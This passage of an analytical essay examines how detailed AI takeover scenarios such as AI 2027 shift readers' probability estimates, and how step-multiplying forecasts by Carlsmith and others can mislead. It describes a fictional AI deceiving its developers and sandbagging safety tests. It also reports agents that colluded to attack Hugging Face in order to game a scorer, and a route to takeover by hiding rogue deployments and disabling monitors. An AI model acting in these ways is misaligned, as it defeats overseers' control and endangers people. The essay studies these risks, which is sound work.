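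The diversity of the examples also matters. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked Italians how likely it was that a randomly chosen businessman would travel to a European city in the next month. Some people read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", and others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, mostly using questions of this kind, people gave higher estimates when the examples were diverse. Five takeover stories with quite different plots would probably raise readers' estimates of a takeover more than five versions of the story in which a company loses control of its best model.

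In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which more detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already recall the details themselves. They argue that detail makes an event more complex and so harder to think about, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. A long scenario might therefore do little to persuade AI researchers, who already know most of its ingredients, and might even make takeover seem less likely to some of them.

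Attaching a small probability to each route can also make people think the whole outcome less likely, as Karmarkar and Kupor found in 2023. In one of their scenarios, everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants who also saw the 58% divided among seven kinds of flea, at around 8% each, rated the infection as less likely than those who saw only the total.

Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original data and found that a small minority of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. They then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Participants who mentioned the 58% showed no effect. Some of the others had averaged the small numbers instead of adding them. Someone who hears that there are ten routes to takeover, each with a 1% chance, could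 make the same mistake and conclude that the total risk is about 1%. The total is 10% if no two of the routes can happen together.

### Experiments with texts about AI

We therefore can't predict from general psychology whether a takeover story will make a reader think a takeover is more likely. Experiments that used texts about AI are more relevant, though most of those texts were short.

In the largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation,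 and found no consistent evidence that it does.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

The capability question mixed up two claims by asking how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone can think a large asteroid is capable of ending civilisation without expecting one to do so this century. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after their first study and added a separate question about how likely each outcome was within ten years. In their main results, they don't report whether the existential headlines changed the answers to that question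 for existential harm. Their experiments show that a few headlines can make people more willing to agree that AI could be catastrophic, but not that people became more inclined to expect a catastrophe.

Longer texts can have larger effects. In a US survey experiment in May 2024, 877 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, 829 read a similar article on its benefits, and 1,330 read only a short definition. On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered people's ratings of AI's future effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.8 points, and lowered support for developing AI by about 0.7. The article on benefits raised the ratings by 0.4 and support by about 0.2. But the articles covered everyday matters such as facial recognition and pupils' writing skills, and the survey had no questions about takeover.

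Some evidence suggests that scary pictures add little. The survey experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* combined short texts with images of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The texts made a modest difference. Among people who read a sentence warning that AI could spell the end of humanity, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a sentence about social progress. The images made no difference. If vividness persuaded people by itself, the menacing film AIs should have had some effect. But most people have seen such images before, and a still picture doesn't explain how anything would happen, which is the main thing a scenario offers.

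A takeover story may convince someone that the risk is real without getting them to join a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. Messages about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, did better.

People who have already thought hard about the question are difficult to persuade. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither materially changed the other's views.

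The general public, by contrast, seems to have hardly any settled number to change. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

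The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference, which is far larger than any plausible effect of a story. Someone who moves from 2% to 4% after reading a scenario has doubled her answer, but she might have given a tiny fraction of 1% if the question had been worded differently. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that forecasters in this area get very slow feedback about their accuracy, so she won't soon learn how accurate her answer was.

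None of these experiments gave people a full takeover scenario and measured their credence in takeover before and after. A good test would need at least three groups. One would read a story like *AI 2027*, another would read an equally detailed story in which people keep control, and the last would read a plain list of the routes to takeover. If the list changed credence as much as the takeover story did, readers probably learned about routes they hadn't considered. If the takeover story had a much larger effect, vividness would be a better explanation.

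### When a story should change a reader's mind

If a reader learns from a story of a real possibility that her estimate of the probability of takeover left out, she should raise the estimate. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing new about that probability from fiction, because she would already have considered every route to takeover, but real people overlook things, as some of the forecasters in Istanbul and the doctors with the short list may have done.

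This is hard to distinguish from inflation. Suppose the reader who went from 5% to 15% had originally assigned 3% to a model escaping from a company and gaining control, 1% to a military AI doing so, and 1% to everything else. She then reads a scenario she had never thought of, in which governments and businesses gradually hand decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back.

She should write down the new route in one plain sentence, without the story's names and dates, and estimate its probability. Suppose she says 3%. She had already set aside 1% for everything else, partly to cover routes she hadn't thought of, so she reduces that to 0.5%. If no two of these routes can happen together, her new total is 3% + 1% + 3% + 0.5%, or 7.5%. Learning about the new route justifies an increase of 2.5 points, but she has raised her credence by 10. Unless she can say what else she learned,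 the other 7.5 points are inflation.

She might also have learned, for example, that companies already let AI systems do more of their security work than she had realised, which would make one of the routes she already knew about more likely. Unlike how real the story felt, that is a claim about the world that she can check. But if she already knew about the route and found no new reason to think it more likely, her credence should stay at 5%. Carroll's students were in this position, since they all knew that either candidate could win.

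Her 3% estimate for the new route may itself be too high, because she makes it just after reading a gripping story about that route. To check, she can show the plain sentence to somebody who hasn't read the story and ask for his estimate. If he says 1%, she should be able to point to a fact or an argument in the story that explains the difference. If she can't, she should suspect that the storytelling raised her estimate.

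She might also treat the story as evidence in itself, because nobody could write something so convincing about an impossible event. It is usually weak evidence, since skilled writers can make most things convincing. By Bayes' rule, its strength depends on how much more likely such a convincing story would be in a world where takeover is coming than in a world where it isn't. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, it should move a credence of 5% to about 5.5%. Conversely, if many capable people tried to describe a route to takeover and every attempt depended on a step that experts could show to be impossible, that would be some evidence against takeover.

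A story can also distort a reader's view of which routes matter most. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories in popular books make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Our reader has a detailed picture of a gradual handover but knows the military route only by name. She may come to see the handover as the main danger simply because she knows more about how it would happen.

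Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and to unpack the alternatives to the diagnosis they have in mind. For the gradual handover, that means thinking just as concretely about how it might fail. A court could order a government to put people back in charge of certain decisions, or a string of expensive errors could lead companies to do so themselves. She may have overlooked these possibilities too. If she thinks these events would stop two-thirds of the handovers she had imagined, the new route's probability falls from 3% to 1%, and her total is 5.5%.

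## AI 2027 as a test case

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a useful test case for these ideas because it is detailed and widely read, and enough time has passed to check its early chapters. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever firm leads the field, and its Chinese rival DeepCent.

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, it is using a model named Agent-1 to improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could with people alone. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the next model, Agent-2. A month later, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which can do the work of the best human programmers faster. By September it has Agent-4, whose 300,000 copies make a year of algorithmic progress every week.

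Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a few areas that are easy to check, it rewarded looking honest as much as being honest. Agent-4 aims to keep doing research and gaining influence, and will deceive the company to do so. Tests produce odd results, such as Agent-4 doing better at certain safety research when testers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, and the reader chooses an ending.

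In AI 2027's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by being extremely useful to them. China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, but the US president turns them down. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs propose a joint successor, Consensus-1. Both governments believe this is a peace deal, but Consensus-1 serves only the two AIs. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its robots then spread through the solar system.

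In the slowdown ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. The merged project switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, which lets researchers catch misalignment as it appears. The superintelligence it eventually builds is loyal to the committee, so humans keep control, but only very few of them. The committee uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. China's AI is also misaligned in this ending, but it is weaker and cooperates in return for resources in deep space.

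### What the authors claim

Kokotajlo and colleagues present all this as one of many possible futures. They say they aimed for accuracy and recommend neither ending. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team says "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Some of the vividness therefore came from his rewrite and has no bearing on whether the forecast is right.

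AI 2027 is concrete for a good reason, which is that nobody can check a vague forecast. Kokotajlo wrote a rougher scenario in August 2021 that correctly included American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Nobody could have given him credit for those if he had written only that AI would become important.

The title "AI 2027" has misled people. In November 2025, the team added a note explaining that 2027 was their modal year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The modal year is the most likely one, while the median is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 6% to 2031, and spreads the rest over later years. Her modal year is 2027, but her median is 2031, and she thinks there is an 85% chance that the event won't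 happen in 2027.

The single most likely story can be far from typical. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, yet that sequence comes up less than 3% of the time and is far from a typical result. A scenario built by choosing the most likely next event each time has the same defect. Every model arrives on schedule and works, and no recession or unrelated war intervenes. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, more or less conceded this. He suspected that real events would be much less clean, since history usually is, and said the team had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short.

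An unrealistically smooth story could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about the outcome, since a recession might delay dangerous AI and a war might make governments less careful with it. Its dates are more likely to be too early than too late, because a long project can run late in many ways but finish early in only a few.

### Six steps, or four

The race ending reduces to six steps. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

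| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | 0.8 | 80% |
| China steals the leading model | 0.5 | 40% |
| The leading system is misaligned | 0.6 | 24% |
| Its overseers carry on despite warning signs | 0.7 | 17% |
| The US and Chinese AIs strike a deal | 0.5 | 8% |
| AI takes control | 0.6 | 5% |

On these numbers, *AI 2027* has about a 5% chance of being right, but takeover is more likely than that, because it doesn't require two of the steps in the story. If China never stole a model, OpenBrain could still build a misaligned one and hand it too much power. If the two AIs never struck a deal, the American one might still take control alone. Without those two steps, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 20%.

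That is four times as high, and the only change is that the reader has stopped insisting on two details. But the 20% is right only if the other four probabilities stay the same whether or not China steals the model and the AIs make a deal. They might not. In the story, the theft heightens the sense of an arms race, and fear of China is the main argument for carrying on with Agent-4. Suppose that the overseers carry on 70% of the time after a theft and 50% of the time without one. Since theft and no theft are equally likely here, the average is:

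0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

Using 0.6 for that step brings the total down from 20% to about 17%. If AI is also less likely to take control without a deal, at 40% instead of 60%, the total falls to about 14%. So dropping a step correctly means averaging over both ways it could go. When a step only adds descriptive detail, both ways give the same answer, so averaging doesn't change the total.

We can test which details of *AI 2027* matter to its ending by reversing them one at a time. Some of the most striking ones have little effect. Readers often doubt that an AI could talk anybody into anything, but Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that their plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The takeover doesn't require the biological weapons either. In the race ending, people probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in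 December 2027, two and a half years before the killing.

The way OpenBrain's models reason is a dull technical detail, but it matters much more. From Agent-3 onwards, they use "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the AIs that automate research still reason mostly in plain English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Neuralese is not one of the six steps, but it affects the probability of two of them, that the leading system ends up misaligned and that its overseers carry on.

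OpenBrain's dominance is harder to classify. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, is a variant in which two strong competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. The team thus treats a single dominant company as a choice that a writer can change while keeping the general theme. Whether takeover is equally likely in both versions is a separate question, which became central to an argument about whether anyone could defend themselves.

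The four remaining steps describe a family of stories, and takeover can also happen outside that family. A gradual handover of decisions to AI systems might not require AI to automate AI research at all. (Joe Carlsmith's well-known estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI also multiplies a few general steps instead of following a plot.)

### Too many steps

Marcus makes the best-known attack on *AI 2027* in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He says the scenario substitutes storytelling for forecasting, and compares it with the Linda problem. He supposes that it depends on eight independent long shots, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and multiplies these to get about 1 in 26 billion.

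Marcus is right that the scenario has almost no chance of happening as written, and his comparison with Linda fairly describes any reader who thought otherwise. But AI 2027 says much the same when it calls itself one of many possible futures. The 1 in 26 billion figure would be an odd estimate of the danger, and Marcus doesn't consistently treat it as one. He writes that if one step comes late, the whole timeline moves back, which would delay the outcome without preventing it. He also says that he can't promise AGI won't arrive within ten years, and that we are unprepared for it.

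The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. Eight independent steps at 50% each give 1 in 256, while eight at 80% each give 17%. Independence is also a poor assumption, because an AI that can automate AI research would make several of the later technical steps more likely.

Marcus's better complaint is that the team gave no probabilities for alternative scenarios. The team explored other branches and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for other people's best scenarios. But the two endings share everything up to October 2027, so they are a narrow sample of possible futures. Readers get no help judging how likely it is that AI progress stalls in 2026, or that a government intervenes long before any committee has to vote.

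### A weak argument for the date

A different criticism concerns the statistical model behind the dates. The team estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding work of the best engineers much faster and more cheaply. One method used AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. The team started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and estimated how long it would take to reach the length they thought a superhuman coder would need.

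In about 40% of the simulated futures, the time horizon doubled at a steady rate. In about another 40%, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. The sum of this series is finite:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months, the time horizon in the model has doubled infinitely many times, whatever its starting value, and AI can do tasks of any length. A computational physicist who went through the code reported that when someone changed the initial time horizon from 15 minutes to an absurd 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

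The curve needed to hold for only a few years, since the model switches to another method once AI reaches the required horizon. But a forecast that hardly responds to present abilities still needs strong independent reasons for its shape, and the team's reasons were weak. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. In July 2025, the team reported updates that made the median date a year and a half later.

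All of this concerns the first of the six steps, and mainly its date. If the argument for 2027 is weak, a reader should spread her probability over more years, but she has learned nothing about whether the system that eventually automates research will be misaligned. A delay might lower the risk by giving people time to prepare, but that claim would need a separate argument.

### A missing step

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) implies that the story has too few steps, whereas Marcus thought it had too many. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. This is an unstated conjunct, and he thinks it conflicts with the rest of the story, in which AI has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover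 the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors and air filters.

He estimates that in the final attack, cleaner air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant detection of infections by three, and a stronger immune response by one and a half, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that would otherwise spread from each infected person to 15 others would then spread to fewer than one on average, and die out. He makes similar arguments about hacking, where AI could help programmers find their bugs before attackers do, and about persuasion, where people could have their own AI advisers. He grants that such a war would still be extremely dangerous, but thinks that even a fair chance of failure might deter an AI from attacking.

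An unstated conjunct makes a story look more likely than it is. Suppose that the last step, in which AI takes control, has a 60% chance if defences stand still but only a 20% chance if they keep up, and that the two cases are equally likely. The last step then has a 40% chance overall, and the probability of all four steps falls from 20% to about 13%.

Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the advisers and defensive systems Buterin wants would have to come from misaligned AIs. Those AIs could fund many impressive safety projects and leave out the few that would stop them. Tom Davidson, another researcher, objected that this would be risky for the AIs, because the company's staff could ask human experts which defences were promising and notice what was missing. Kokotajlo thought some people would notice but would never persuade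 enough of the others.

This is a good answer within the story, but it adds the condition that every developer with a powerful enough AI must either fail to align it or be too far behind for success to matter. Kokotajlo said he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, although at least one of them would have to get alignment right, and he expected the extra work to take it more than three months. Others in the discussion pointed out that companies train their models in similar ways, so their failures would probably be similar too, and that several misaligned AIs might join forces. The number of leading companies therefore matters to the outcome. In early 2026, the team estimated that the gap between the top American companies was zero to two months, whereas the story had three to nine.

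Buterin's argument about disease also applies more to extinction than to takeover. By 2030 in the story, the AIs already run the armies and the economy, and good air filters would not give people back control of either. His arguments about hacking and persuasion matter more for takeover because they apply to the earlier period, when the AIs are gaining control.

### What has come true

When a step in a story happens, its probability becomes 1, so the probability of the whole story is divided by the step's previous probability. If China stole America's leading model tomorrow, the six-step story would jump from 5% to 10%, and people would call *AI 2027* prophetic. But the chance of the four-step version would rise only from 17% to 20%, even if we assume, as before, that a theft makes overseers more reckless. If better security permanently ruled out a theft, the six-step story could no longer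 happen, but the four-step version would still have a 14% chance. Surprising details that come true improve a story's reputation the most, but they may barely change the probability of its conclusion.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own early predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

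Individual predictions had mixed results. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of a typical run of the team's model but well behind the published graph, which contained an error. At 65% of the original pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power to slow.

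This is a respectable record, and a reader who had expected AI to stall in 2025 should have changed her mind. But the race and slowdown endings are identical until October 2027, so correct predictions about 2025 don't make either ending more likely relative to the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that their forecast up to the end of 2026 rests largely on extending existing trends and is much less certain afterwards. Their success with those trends is only a weak reason to trust their predictions about a committee vote or a treaty between two AIs.

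#### Faster research

The evidence from 2026 bears on particular steps more directly, and much of it comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In May, METR (2026) criticised a risk report by Anthropic, partly because the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR has since assessed that speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It also reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

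In the scenario, AI nearly doubles the speed of software research by the end of 2026. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions in early 2026, the closest real figure came from a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding speed. Coding is only part of the work, and experiments still have to wait for computing power, so the team concluded that software research as a whole was speeding up by much less. This is some evidence for the first step, but it is far from showing that AI has automated AI research. In 2025, Marcus doubted that AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of that year, and based on the team's grading, he seems to have been largely right about the date.

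Faster research could affect whether a model is misaligned and how its overseers would respond, but only indirectly, by leaving people less time to study each model before the next one replaced it.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

The most dramatic new evidence concerns the third step. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with large numbers of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

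There is now much less reason to doubt that AI systems would work together against their developer's instructions, on a large scale and over several days. In *AI 2027*, single copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand. Some of the real agents likewise risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Both are cases of misalignment, but the real agents wanted a passing score, which is very different from wanting lasting influence over the world, as Agent-4 does.

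Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This figure describes progress along a route to takeover, but it could easily be misread as a probability. Agents would first have to set up a hidden "rogue deployment" inside an AI company. They would then have to disable the systems meant to catch it, draw in newer and more capable models, and end up running the company as people handed over more of the work. Finally, governments and armed forces would have to depend on these systems enough for the agents to seize power. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five happening would be about 17%. At 90% each, it would be 59%.

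METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, had already provided some evidence for the first of her steps. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Cotra expected them to be capable of a lasting, well-hidden one within about six months.

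Her route has no theft by China, no committee vote and no deal between rival AIs, yet it depends on most of the same essential steps as *AI 2027*. The attack is therefore relevant to the four-step version, even though nothing quite like it happens in the scenario. She also fears that future agents will hide their actions better, or that companies will play down what they find, so that no warning as clear as this one arrives in time. If so, the step "its overseers carry on despite warning signs" was too specific, because takeover requires them to carry on whether or not they have seen any signs.

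A reader could update the illustrative calculation with this evidence. If the evidence about AI research raises the first step from 0.8 to 0.9, and the attack raises the chance of misalignment from 0.6 to 0.7, the four-step total rises from 20% to about 26%. She might also think that a public scandal will make overseers more careful, especially since OpenAI let outside investigators examine the attack while its own inquiry was still under way. Lowering the fourth step from 0.7 to 0.6 would bring the total back down to about 23%. She has no reason to change her estimates for the theft or the deal between the AIs. Her estimate for the last step should change only a little, because breaking into one company's systems for a few days is far easier than taking lasting control from every government.

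## Multiplying steps and counting routes

The numbers in the six-step calculation for *AI 2027* were invented. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had already done a similar calculation with numbers he believed. People still argue about Carlsmith's calculation, mostly over whether multiplying steps made takeover look too unlikely. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count up routes until takeover looks nearly certain.

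### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans based on a fairly accurate understanding of what they could gain from power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

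| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power against people's wishes than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
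| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5.4% in the fifth row is the closest figure to a probability of AI takeover. The last premise is largely a judgment about stakes, since someone who expected the AIs to create a wonderful future could accept the first five premises but reject the last.

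The premises mention no company, country or weapon, and Carlsmith said he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that one of them was false. Still, he treated the total as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit them, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of curiosity despite weak incentives.

He didn't put much trust in the exact figure. Low-end guesses for the premises gave him about 0.1% and high-end guesses about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had revised. Now that companies openly compete to build AI agents, many readers would set the first two premises to 100%. That change alone gives 9.9%.

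### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had got through four of them. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

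Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this forecast as an example of a general error, in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a result that is far too low.

He thinks the main cause is that people don't update on the earlier stages. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate, who had a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary outsider, who had a 45% chance of passing each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is then about 50%, as Silver said. But ordinary outsiders rarely pass four stages in a row, so a candidate who does is probably a strong one. Once Trump has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 59%. His chance of passing all six was about 6% from the start, roughly four times what Silver's method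 gives.

According to Yudkowsky, even people who know they should update tend to update too little, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than experiencing one.

People also treat optional steps, like the theft in *AI 2027*, as required. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump avoided one by collecting enough delegates in the fifth stage.

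The last cause is a reluctance to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Five steps at 90% each have a combined probability of 59%, and five at 80% have 33%. If an outcome has a 90% chance and somebody splits it into ten equally likely steps, each step has a probability of about 99%. Most people would feel reckless writing down 99% ten times. If they write 90% instead, the combined probability falls to 35%.

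The Alignment Forum version of *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that people who know about the conjunction fallacy may be especially easy to mislead in this way. They have learned from the Linda problem to distrust a long list of conjuncts, and a motivated sceptic can always make the list longer.

### Why people still multiply

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities can't be a fallacy. Any mistakes come from the numbers or the choice of steps. Yudkowsky recommends that nobody use this style of reasoning, but that doesn't follow from the three problems he describes. Several readers complained in the comments that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" makes it too easy to dismiss an estimate for having many stages, without showing that any of its numbers are wrong.

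Yudkowsky's essay ridicules the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics would work. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had multiplied about 30 probabilities, and Yudkowsky didn't say which of them were mistaken. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

One commenter gave a sound version of the criticism. On Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to and including the years in the freezer. If it did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would make nearly all the later problems easier to solve. To get the right answer, Kaufman would have had to work out how surprises like this would affect each later number. Few people could do that 30 times, which is a good practical reason to use fewer steps. But another commenter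 quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting research, who remembered the best forecasters multiplying steps all the time.

Carlsmith had discussed the fallacy in his original report. He replied that when an argument has very few premises, it can be hard to see how many things have to be true, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises: such systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying these gives 4.6%.

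Strictly speaking, that is too low. Any future that satisfies all six original premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter version can't be less likely than the longer one, which came to 5.1%. Carlsmith rounds both to 5% and reasonably says small differences are noise. He also admits the check is weak, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

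Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the distortion was much greater. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he described the report's probabilities as mostly an exercise in the multiple-stage fallacy. He gave Carlsmith's three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and suspected that even this was too low.

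The number of steps can't account for most of this gap, because one total was still 17 times the other when both men used the same three steps. Carlsmith's habit of thinking in six steps may have lowered his three numbers as well, but the two also disagreed about AI itself. One gave a 35% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, and the other gave 95%. Soares evidently also saw these as disagreements about AI, since he addressed them before the form of the argument.

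In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims are conjunctive by nature, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Forecasters should multiply the probabilities in such cases, and the answer should be tiny. In other cases, one underlying fact affects several of the steps, and Carlsmith advises making that fact a separate premise. For Silver's forecast, the premise would be that Trump is a really effective campaigner. The forecaster would then estimate Trump's chances if the premise is true and if it is false, as in the example of the strong candidate and the ordinary outsider.

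### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The same dispute started again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and offered his own estimate in five stages. He gave these chances of avoiding disaster at each stage, assuming that everything before it had failed:

- 10% that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents;
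- 70% that ordinary training is enough to align them;
- 70% that more sophisticated methods align them;
- 60% that people notice a near miss and shut the AIs down;
- 20% that the AIs are unable to kill or disempower everyone.

A disaster requires all five to fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

He doesn't find this number reassuring. He thinks it makes a misaligned superintelligence more likely to kill you than a car crash.

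Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate suffers from all three problems on Yudkowsky's list. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this objection. Harms quotes him as saying that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

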